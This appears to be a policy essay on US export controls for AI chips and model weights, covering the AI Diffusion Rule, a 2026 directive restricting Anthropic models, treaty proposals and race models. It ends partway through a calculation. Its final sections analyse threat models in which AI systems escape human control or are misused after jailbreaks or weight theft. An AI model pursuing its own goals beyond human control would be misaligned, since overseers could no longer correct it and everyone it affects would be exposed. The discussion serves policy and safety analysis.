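The knowledge standard applies to several facts, some much easier to establish than others. A data centre operator knows how many chips it has promised each customer, because it has to allocate and bill for them. It can also ask who owns the customer. A determined buyer could hide behind a nominee, but the operator can at least check the answer against company registers, payment records and the people who use the account.

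It is harder to discover what the customer does with the chips. A cloud provider doesn't normally read its customers' code or data, and customers have good commercial reasons to refuse such access. High power use might suggest a large training run, but it wouldn't establish whether the finished model will serve an army, a bank or both. The May 2025 statement depended on this sort of fact. The November rule mostly avoids the problem by relying on headquarters and capacity, but still faces it in the recommender exception and with foreign developers who train models for Chinese companies.

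A supplier's knowledge also depends on when it makes the sale. The seller of a server has to judge what the data centre "is providing or will provide", but it may be unable to foresee a contract signed two years later. If the seller made proper checks and gave the required warning, it is probably safe from liability, and responsibility passes to the operator. The operator may be a foreign company with no American staff or assets, although it will usually want to buy more American chips.

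The presumption against silent data centres helps with deliberate ignorance because it gives sellers a reason to ask questions they would rather avoid, and honest operators a reason to answer. But it can't ensure that the answers are true. If a Chinese company rents through a convincing front in Singapore, the seller and the operator may both lack knowledge, and the company gets its computing power without either of them breaking the rule.

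BIS couldn't determine the size of a training run even from accurate knowledge of the customer and its capacity. Over 90 days, a tenant with 12 million TPP might train one model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP or twenty models with 10^23 FLOP each, and the clause doesn't distinguish between the two cases. None of the duties the law firms describe requires anyone to count FLOP.

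## Country tiers combined with compute limits

The November 2026 rule combines a customer's nationality with a quantity of compute, but only for customers from a few countries. A more ambitious design would sort all countries into tiers, allow trusted countries more compute than others, and apply some common rule to everyone. The United States has twice tried country tiers with compute limits, but a common rule that also binds American developers has only been proposed.

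One argument for tiers is that banning sales to only a few countries lets smugglers buy chips elsewhere and send them to China. The United States restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023 partly for this reason, and smugglers then turned to Southeast Asia. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) compared this to whack-a-mole and predicted that further controls would push the trade elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Eighteen months later, BIS added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries to its list. This fits the prediction, although BIS's concern about Brazil doesn't prove that smugglers had moved there.

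Limits on quantity let a government concentrate on large clusters. A university with 500 chips can't train a frontier model in a reasonable time, so officials can let its order through and spend their effort on an order for 50,000. Tiers also let countries earn access to more chips by guarding them better or, under some proposals, by regulating their own AI developers.

### Four tiers for computers in the 1990s

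President Clinton announced a tiered system for high-performance computers in October 1995, eighteen months after the end of CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export-control committee. The system took effect in January 1996 and measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

| Tier | Main members | Fastest computer allowed without a licence, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
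| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No limit, but exporters kept records |
| 2 | Most of Latin America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, the Middle East | 7,000 MTOPS for civil users; 2,000 for military or weapons-related users |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Almost a complete embargo |

The Tier 3 rules combined a country list with a test of the user, so a Chinese weather service could buy a 5,000 MTOPS computer without a licence, but a Chinese weapons laboratory needed one. The 2022 supercomputer clause did not distinguish between these two users.

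The exporter had to determine what kind of customer it had. In 1996 Silicon Graphics, an American manufacturer, sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, without a licence. Congress responded in 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If a reviewing agency objected, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

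The limits soon fell behind the market. Clinton and then President George W. Bush raised the civil limit for Tier 3 from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in July 1999, 20,000 in February 2000, 28,000 in August 2000, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 in January 2002. These five increases, announced within thirty months, multiplied the limit by 27. The August 2000 change also ended the distinction between civil and military users in Tier 3, and the January 2001 change merged the top two tiers. A single H100 is roughly 350 times as fast at 64-bit precision as the last limit allowed, though MTOPS and FLOP per second aren't exactly comparable.

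Faster ordinary computers caused most of this trouble. Without the increases in the limits, exporters would soon have needed licences for common business machines that foreign manufacturers could also supply. Buyers could also link several permitted computers into a cluster. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, judged the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines and couldn't prevent clustering. The Commerce Department stopped using MTOPS in 2006, and only a reduced form of the tiers survives in a licence exception for computers.

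This history is stronger evidence against fixed speed limits than against country tiers. A limit on aggregate TPP addresses part of the clustering problem, because splitting a large order of advanced chips into a hundred small ones doesn't change the total. But chips slower than the control threshold still don't count toward the limit, and regulators have to raise it as hardware improves.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

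BIS returned to tiers in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, divided countries into three groups. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country, the buyer and the quantity. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

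| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Closed model weights above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 others, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence if the owner is also headquartered in the group and makes certain promises | Companies headquartered in the group could receive them under security conditions |
| Middle group | All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Emirates | Small orders without a licence, licences up to a national allocation, and more for validated operators | Only companies headquartered in a close ally could store them there, under security conditions |
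| Embargoed group | Macau and Country Group D:5 | Presumption of denial | No storage allowed |

The promises that allied buyers made were partly activity-based. A German data centre had to certify that it would get BIS's permission before renting a company from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. The promise didn't cover smaller rentals, including many that BIS restricted in November 2026.

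### Allocations for the middle group

Buyers in the middle group had three ways to get chips. The first was the low-volume exception, which allowed each buyer about 1,700 H100s a year if the exporter notified BIS. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the exception limited total volume, not the number of shipments.

The Carnegie Endowment thought this limit was more than research or small businesses typically needed. It also pointed out that a company could set up shell organisations and claim the exception for each. Thirty shells could together have received about 51,000 H100s in a year. Carnegie suggested a limit of about 300 H100s, doubling each year for three years as chips improved.

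Above the low-volume limit, a buyer could apply for a licence under a national allocation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the standard allocation as 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and says a country could double it by giving the United States government certain assurances. The allocation was a single total for 2025 to 2027. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, BIS would presume approval until a country used up its allocation and presume denial after that.

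BIS intended the allocations to let these countries train any model short of the frontier. The arithmetic suggests that they were looser than that. At 16 bits, 790 million TPP is about 4.9 × 10^19 operations a second. At 40% of peak speed:

10^26 ÷ (4.9 × 10^19 × 0.4) ≈ 5.1 million seconds, or about 59 days

A company with its country's whole allocation could therefore have trained a model at the rule's frontier threshold in two months. In practice, the allocation would probably have arrived over three years and gone to several buyers. The allocation also did not depend on a country's size, so India received no more than Luxembourg. Carnegie thought 50,000 H100s would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries, but that India would reach the limit quickly.

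### Validated data-centre operators

The third way was to become a validated end user, a company that BIS approves in advance if it accepts security conditions. BIS split its existing validated end user programme for data centres in two. Companies headquartered in allied-group countries could apply for universal status, which let them build in any middle-group country under one authorisation. Companies from the middle group could apply only for national status, which covered one country at a time.

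Universal operators could put no more than 25% of their computing power in the middle group of countries and no more than 7% in any one of those countries. American operators also had to keep more than half of theirs in the United States. National operators had their own limits, which rose over time.

Suppose three companies each wanted to run 100,000 H100s in Poland. A French company with universal status would have needed about 1.4 million H100s worldwide to stay within the 7% limit. A Polish company would have needed national status, since the standard allocation was half the size of its order. A Chinese company would have faced a presumption of denial. If the French company had built in Germany instead, it would have needed neither a licence nor validation.

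Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, described the security conditions in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast discussion of the new rule. Operators had to account for their chips twice a year, let BIS inspect their sites, and meet physical and cybersecurity standards. The standards protected model weights as well as chips, because someone who steals a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it. Heim explained that operators could check a chip's location by timing how long its replies took to reach other computers.

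These conditions favoured large companies. A big American cloud provider already has lawyers, security staff and government certifications, while a small provider in Nepal might never get through the process. Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, pointed out that the rule could remove many of the big providers' competitors, yet Google, Amazon and Microsoft didn't support it. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, expected Nvidia to lose sales because the West didn't have enough data centres to take all the chips that would have gone elsewhere.

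### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule also created a new control category for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A developer needed a licence or an exception to keep such weights in a foreign data centre. Foreign customers could still use these models over the internet, because BIS placed no new restrictions on applications or programming interfaces.

Model weights are files, so anyone who steals them can copy them and send them anywhere immediately. A country list is therefore much harder to enforce for weights than for chips, which is why BIS attached security conditions even to storage by trusted companies.

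The control exempted models whose weights the developer had published. Heim said that no public model had crossed the threshold at the time. But a developer would have needed permission to store a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model in an insecure data centre in Brazil, and no permission to post a similar model online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download it. BIS said the exemption followed its general practice. The exemption also meant that the rule protected developers' secrets much better than it prevented dangerous capabilities from spreading.

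### What an American company could train at home

The Diffusion Rule did not limit the size of training runs in the United States. An American laboratory that bought chips for a data centre in Texas wasn't exporting anything, so it needed no licence and was not subject to an allocation. It could train a model with 10^27 or 10^28 FLOP there, and the control on model weights would apply only if it sent the weights abroad. A Brazilian company could rent the same chips for a run of that size, but it would have needed a licence to export closed weights to Brazil.

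If anything, the Diffusion Rule encouraged companies to build in the United States, since American operators had to keep most of their computing power there to qualify for universal status. The 10^26 threshold also appeared in a domestic rule, the reporting requirement in Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order a week after BIS announced the Diffusion Rule, so the foreign controls briefly remained after the domestic requirement had ended.

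BIS gave one safety reason for the rule, which was that delaying the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters would give people time to understand the risks of each generation and develop safeguards. This is a good argument if the main danger is that criminals or hostile states get hold of an American model. But the delay offers no protection if the model is dangerous while its American developer is still training or testing it, and the rule didn't require that developer to use the extra time to develop safeguards.

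### Non-enforcement and rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a much simpler one. Kharon, a risk-data firm, also reports a diplomatic reason for the decision: the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Nvidia had also publicly opposed the rule.

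The diplomatic objection is strong. Poland and Portugal are NATO members, and India and Israel are important American partners, yet all four were in the middle group. The rule offered countries larger allocations in exchange for agreements, but it set out no way for them to join the group of close allies, even if they did everything Washington asked.

The objection that the rule added complexity is only partly fair. Before the rule, a cloud company building data centres in the Emirates needed a licence for every shipment, and universal status would have replaced many of those licences with one authorisation. For exports to Poland or Brazil, however, the rule added controls where exporters had needed no licence.

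The Carnegie Endowment proposed keeping the tiers but revising them. It recommended a larger group of close allies that included the whole EU, a clear route for other countries to join, and a higher allocation for India. It also recommended dropping the 7% limit, which it thought added little security beyond the other conditions, but keeping the requirement that American cloud companies hold most of their AI computing power in the United States.

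Carnegie also doubted that Washington had enough staff to negotiate with each country separately. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker one deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company. According to Mondaq, the Trump administration appeared to choose separate negotiations anyway, starting with talks in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

The rule formally remained in the regulations for another eighteen months. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether BIS had followed the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned rescission wasn't yet final enough to review, but that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule under that law. BIS hadn't submitted that order to Congress.

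In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule that would have rescinded parts of the framework and introduced a simpler one. It withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The delay left exporters unsure which older requirements still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) attributes BIS's May 2026 guidance to this confusion.

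BIS formally rescinded the framework in the same November 2026 rule that restricted remote access. According to Holland & Knight, this removed provisions including the worldwide licence requirement, the weights control, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the validation programme for data centres. A Polish company can again buy 100,000 H100s without a licence, unless another restriction applies, for example because it has a Chinese parent company or rents too much computing power to Chinese customers. Buyers in Malaysia generally need a licence even for orders that the small-order exception would have covered.

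### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

In June 2026, when the weights control was still in the regulations but BIS wasn't enforcing it, the Commerce Department used a different method to restrict Anthropic's two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a directive that required the company to get a licence before providing them to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

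The government was apparently concerned about cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, an early version of its best model had found serious security flaws in all the main operating systems and browsers without human help. Woodward and Rogoyski say this kind of ability reportedly led to the directive.

The directive differed from the weights control in almost every respect:

| | Weights control, January 2025 | Directive, June 2026 |
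|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Any developer | Anthropic only |
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 FLOP | Two named models |
| What needed a licence | Sending weights abroad | Providing the models to any foreign person |
| Close allies | Exception available | No general exception |

A directive that names a company lets officials act on a model's test results within days, and nobody has to guess beforehand how much compute will produce a dangerous model. It can also cover a model that became dangerous through clever methods and little training, which a compute threshold would miss.

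The directive didn't cover a competitor with an equally capable model until officials wrote to that company too. Other developers also had less warning, because they had no numerical threshold for checking whether their next model would need a licence. The directive disrupted allies much more than anything in the Diffusion Rule, which at least treated Germany differently from Russia. According to a law-firm alert that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, Commerce authorised release to specific trusted partners, which amounts to a small trusted tier chosen by name.

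Like the Diffusion Rule, the directive required licences for foreigners but not for training. As Woodward and Rogoyski describe it, Anthropic could have kept serving any Americans it could identify, or trained a larger successor.

### Belfield's treaty

A tiered system with a common rule would also have to restrict the countries that design it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes such a system, based on the treaties that govern nuclear energy. He would start with domestic law and use access to chips to spread it to other countries.

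Each member state would regulate training runs above a threshold, initially 10^26 FLOP. At first, developers would have to notify the government before a run. Later they would also have to submit a risk assessment and perhaps a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that nuclear plant operators prepare. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run, and a run should not go ahead unless they could establish that its risks were low enough. Regulators might also decide whether a developer could release the finished model. Belfield expects the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few frontier models.

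His common rule therefore requires a licence above a threshold but sets no fixed ceiling. An American company could train with 10^28 FLOP if it convinced the regulator that the run was safe. This is stricter than the Diffusion Rule, under which the company didn't have to convince anyone, but much looser than Scher and colleagues' ban on training above 10^24 FLOP.

An International AI Agency would set common standards and check whether members followed them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material. The Secure Chips Agreement would forbid members to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state the agency hadn't found compliant. Belfield takes this rule from Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars members from supplying nuclear material to states outside the IAEA's safeguards.

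| Position | What the state would owe | What it could get |
|---|---|---|
| Member that makes chips or essential equipment | The same training rules as other members, plus a registry of chip transfers and a refusal to supply non-compliant states | Its own chips and those of other members |
| Other compliant member | Training rules above the threshold, security standards, chip tracking and monitoring by the agency | Large imports of advanced chips |
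| Outsider or non-compliant member | Nothing until it joins or corrects the breach | No large imports of advanced chips, but ordinary chips as before |

Each state's tier would depend on its conduct, and any state could in principle move up, which answers one of the main complaints about the Diffusion Rule. The agreement would also cover few chips. Belfield cites an estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips are advanced AI chips. A registry could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

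The threat to withhold chips could work because chips become outdated quickly. A country can't stockpile enough to stay at the frontier for long, so it has a continuing reason to comply. Members would also have an economic reason to keep chips away from states with lax rules, since developers there could undercut companies that bear the cost of regulation.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, efforts to train good models with less compute, and attempts to build rival chip industries, but export controls already do this. He also expects complaints that the agreement divides states unfairly, as critics say of the NPT, and thinks the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent having to adopt AI regulation before importing chips.

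Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls and fears of espionage. He argues that the agreement would still be fairer to China than the controls in force in 2024, because it would give China a way to regain access to advanced chips.

Offering China chips in exchange for inspections and limits on training is less attractive to Beijing now. The Commerce Department has since approved large chip sales to China without requiring limits on training, and Beijing has itself restricted imports. It therefore has little reason to accept inspections to get more of these chips. The newer chips that Washington still withholds may be a better incentive.

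It is also unclear what would happen if the United States broke the rules. The agreement is enforced by withholding chips, and American companies design the best ones. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to make chips or supply equipment for them, but both depend on the United States for their security. Belfield relies mainly on governments' fear of unsafe models to make the chip-producing states comply. If the US government lost that fear, other members would still have to regulate their developers to get chips, while American developers might not have to follow the common rule.

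## Does catastrophic risk depend on who trains the model?

Scher and colleagues would ban any large enough training run, no matter who proposed it, because they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, including its builders. The US headquarters test denies a Chinese company the chips for a run that an American company may carry out. That test makes sense as a way to reduce catastrophic risk only if moving training from Chinese to American developers makes a catastrophe less likely. Whether it does depends on the kind of catastrophe and, in some cases, on unsettled questions about AI.

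### Six kinds of catastrophe

| Danger | Example | How the trainer's identity could matter | What stays the same whoever trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A model pursues its own goals and nobody can stop it | Some developers test more, or can better afford to wait | Flaws in methods that all developers use |
| Misuse by a state | A government uses AI for conquest or total surveillance | Governments differ in what they would order a developer to do | Spies can steal a finished model |
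| Misuse by others | A terrorist group gets help in making a pathogen | Some developers guard their models better | The group's intentions |
| Accident | An AI system that runs a power grid fails | Some developers find more faults before release | Mistakes by the grid operator |
| War | A state bombs a rival's data centres before a model is finished | Some projects frighten more powerful enemies | The fear of falling behind for good |
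| Seizure of power | A leader uses obedient AI to ignore courts and elections | Some countries have stronger checks on their leaders | The temptation to use such power |

Someone who didn't train a model may still use it by stealing it. In the essay series Situational Awareness, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American lead, but he also thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could steal their models. In that case, the export rules would keep training under American control but wouldn't prevent China from getting the finished model.

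Of the catastrophic risks, accidents probably depend least on who trains the model. An electricity company can install a well-tested model badly, or rely on it for a job that nobody tested it for. Neither a country list nor a cap on training would do much to prevent these mistakes.

### If nobody can control the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the most direct case that catastrophic risk does not depend on who trains the model. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, their book argues that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, and that this would threaten humanity's survival. If they are right, having a more responsible laboratory build it would at most change when the disaster happens.

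According to a critical review in Lawfare, the book leaves open how hard it is to align a model (make its goals match what people want), whether a misaligned model would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

How much the trainer's identity matters depends on the answers to the three questions. If alignment is impossible with anything like present methods, a developer's care makes little difference. If it's difficult but achievable with two years of extra work, a developer that does the work is much safer than one that skips it. The third question matters too, because problems might appear in weaker models early enough to be fixed, but only a developer willing to stop and look for them would benefit.

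People who want to keep chips from particular actors can still share much of Yudkowsky and Soares's fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider what would happen if AI systems did all AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a model, each doing research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They think people who started such a process at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards, would very probably lose control of it.

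They conclude that one state's loss of control over an AI system would endanger every other state. This gives each state a reason to want actor-based controls that stop its rivals from building such systems, even if it doesn't consider itself virtuous.

### What a lead could buy

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the length of a laboratory's lead over China. He expects the most serious control problems to appear while AI is rapidly improving itself. A laboratory might then need to stop for six months, or move a large share of its computing power from making the model more capable to making it safe. A two-month lead would leave no room for either, but a laboratory with a two-year lead could spend six months on safety and still be eighteen months ahead.

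He adds that once America was clearly going to win, it could offer its rivals a share of AI's peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. He thinks a treaty before then is fanciful, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a similar view. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei presents cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that uses export controls to wall itself off from autocracies. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and says export controls have helped protect their lead in compute.

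The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a developer a lead of one to two years. By its estimate, the safety rules in recent American bills would cost about 1% of a training run, and the next likely demands, outside audits and chip tracking, might cost another 1%. With both in place, a developer with a tenfold advantage would still have about 9.8 times its rival's compute. Even if it used half its compute for safety research, it would have five times as much.

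These estimates partly support the lead-time argument, because they suggest that a leading developer can take precautions without falling behind. But they cover only testing and disclosure, and nobody knows what making a superintelligence safe would require. The lead also helps only if someone decides to use it for safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 Amodei himself called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He would have had little reason to do so if the American lead had already been providing enough time.

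Laboratories also compete with others in their own country. An American company two years ahead of every Chinese developer may be only two months ahead of another American company. Export controls lengthen its lead over Chinese developers but not over its American rival.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turn this kind of competition into a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each must choose how much safety to give up for speed. The model has these parts:

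- The number of teams is n.
- Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. All values in that range are equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
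- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, 1 − e to every other team, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so a team gains little by being reckless.

The simplest case is the one where teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

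s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If that formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. More teams or more enmity means less safety.

When everyone's capabilities are public, the outcome depends on Δ, the difference in capability between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Its AI would then be worth almost s − Δ to it, whereas the leader's AI would be worth (1 − e) × s to it if it accepted defeat. The second team therefore accepts defeat as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader chooses exactly that level (or 1, if Δ is at least as large as e).

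At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster. Raising the lead to 0.6 cuts that chance to 40%. At an enmity of 0.5, any lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas. The percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts.

| Teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities public | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities public |
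|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

In both of these cases, each extra team makes a disaster more likely. But when each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks. Adding teams can then make a disaster less likely if skill matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win.

Surprisingly, public information makes things worse in every row. A leader that can see a close rival has a definite reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates proposals for governments to tell each other about large training runs, although Armstrong and colleagues also think building trust and sharing discoveries would reduce enmity.

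### What the model implies for chip controls

In this model, a rule that keeps chips from one country can reduce risk by removing teams or by lengthening the leader's lead. But only the lead over the second team affects the winner's safety, so if the top two teams are American, keeping chips from a Chinese team in third place does not change it.

Denial could also increase enmity. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the winner's safety would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375. Supporters of denial would need to show that controls increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so the model can't show whether controls would help.

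Nationality itself has no role in the model, so a Chinese team and an American team with the same capability and the same rivals would choose the same level of safety. Someone who thinks American developers are inherently more careful has to add that assumption to the model.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to a contract in which every firm promises to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's prize goes to causes that the losers value too. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3. If the firms pledge half the prize and regard the donations as only 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls to 0.625 and safety rises to 0.48. Aschenbrenner's deal would also share the benefits, but he would offer it only once the rivals knew they were losing,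 by which time they might have spent years cutting corners on safety.

The model is crude. The teams make a single choice, learn nothing from earlier systems, and are all equally hostile to each other. It also assumes that safety always slows development. If Astral Codex Ten is right that present safety rules cost 1–2% as much as a training run, a developer currently gains very little by being reckless, which is the high-μ case where the model predicts the least danger. The risk would be more worrying if controlling an AI system someday took half a developer's compute or a year's delay.

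### Would rivals hold back?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main assumptions of people who want America to race to build superintelligence, including that the first such system would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that these assumptions make racing self-defeating. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its own makers if they lost control of it. To give a decisive advantage, it would also have to improve too fast for rivals to respond, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it.

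They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side would like to hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, both states score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back then scores 10p on average, while racing scores 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is greater than 1/9, so a state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will hold back.

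That result depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. If a lone racer scored 12, each side would do better by racing no matter what the other did, and trust would not help. Aschenbrenner's fear that countries would break a treaty makes sense if the true score is high. Katzke and Futerman think it is low, because the lone racer would still face war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power at home.

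Their own example shows how hard this is to judge. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, so it races. If it thought Chinese dominance was only a quarter as bad, a 20% chance of it would be equivalent to a 5% chance of extinction, and it would hold back. People who agree about the technology can therefore disagree about whether to race because they differ over how bad losing the race would be.

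Recent models of AI races differ on how much a shared danger deters developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that it doesn't deter them at all in a strict winner-takes-all race. A misaligned AI would harm a developer equally whether it or a rival built it, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice between deploying now and letting a rival go first.

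*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more hopeful. It considers two firms that continually choose a speed between a complete pause and a full race, and that risk disaster once their AI becomes more capable than safety methods can handle. Evenly matched firms can both pause while they are only a little above that level, but they race once they are far beyond it. Faster progress on safety, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour slowing down. Racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. If this is roughly right, an agreement to slow down has a better chance before developers go far past what they know how to control.

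*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy, which prevents proper public debate. A longer American lead might therefore leave more time for safety work while making some of that work harder.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, a state that was falling behind in developing one might attack its rival's data centres before the project was finished. China and the United States would each have this motive if the other were ahead, so changing who trains the model changes which state feels threatened but doesn't remove the threat. Secrecy wouldn't easily solve the problem, because rivals who can't steal the project's research have more reason to attack. If they can steal it, the leader loses its lead.

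Aschenbrenner agrees that the temptation to strike first would be tremendous, but thinks a large lead would make the period safer, because rivals would see they couldn't win and would negotiate. That is possible, but it would require a government to accept permanent inferiority calmly. The lead that gives American engineers time to test a model could also prompt another government to attack.

### Rogue groups and ambitious leaders

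Terrorist misuse is the clearest reason to ask who gets advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. With step-by-step help from AI, a similar group might produce a pathogen that could spread around the world. Defenders would have trouble keeping up, because developing a cure takes much longer than a virus takes to spread, and operators of water and power systems can take years to fix known software flaws.

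Inspecting such a group's training plans, however carefully, would not make it a suitable customer. That doesn't mean every company in a rival state is unsuitable. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists and small pariah states, and argue that China shares this interest. To restrain the great powers, they rely mainly on each power's ability to sabotage the others' projects. Their argument supports lists of named groups and checks on unknown buyers much better than it supports the headquarters test.

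A terrorist group is unlikely to train a frontier model of its own. It is more likely to steal one, jailbreak one, or download one whose developer published the weights. A trustworthy company that openly releases a dangerous model could therefore do more harm than an untrustworthy start-up with a few hundred chips. How a developer protects and releases its model matters more for this risk than where the developer is based.

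The trainer's government matters most for state misuse and seizure of power. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently. AI could monitor every citizen for dissent, and robot police would never refuse an order or join a coup. Dictatorships have ended partly because soldiers and officials stopped obeying.

Katzke and Futerman reply that the same technology would threaten democracy in the United States. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A race would make this worse, because developers would have to work quickly and secretly, with little oversight. Amodei evidently sees some of this danger too. According to The Decoder, his essay treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a potential instrument of AI tyranny.

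The two risks are real but unequal. An American president who tried to seize power with AI would have to overcome courts, elections, state governments and a free press, while China's leader already faces no comparable checks. This is a good reason to prefer that an American developer build such a powerful system first, if someone must. It is a weaker reason to hurry, since anyone controlling a system that could defeat any army could presumably also defy a court order. Preserving those checks would require laws about who controls the model, which a chip export rule does not provide.

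### When moving a training run helps

A small calculation shows how these arguments fit together. Divide the chance of catastrophe into a common part, which every builder would face because nobody's methods are good enough, and a specific part, which depends on the builder's care and intentions. The common part is C and the specific part is S. Catastrophe is avoided only if neither part goes wrong, so:

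chance of catastrophe = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − S)

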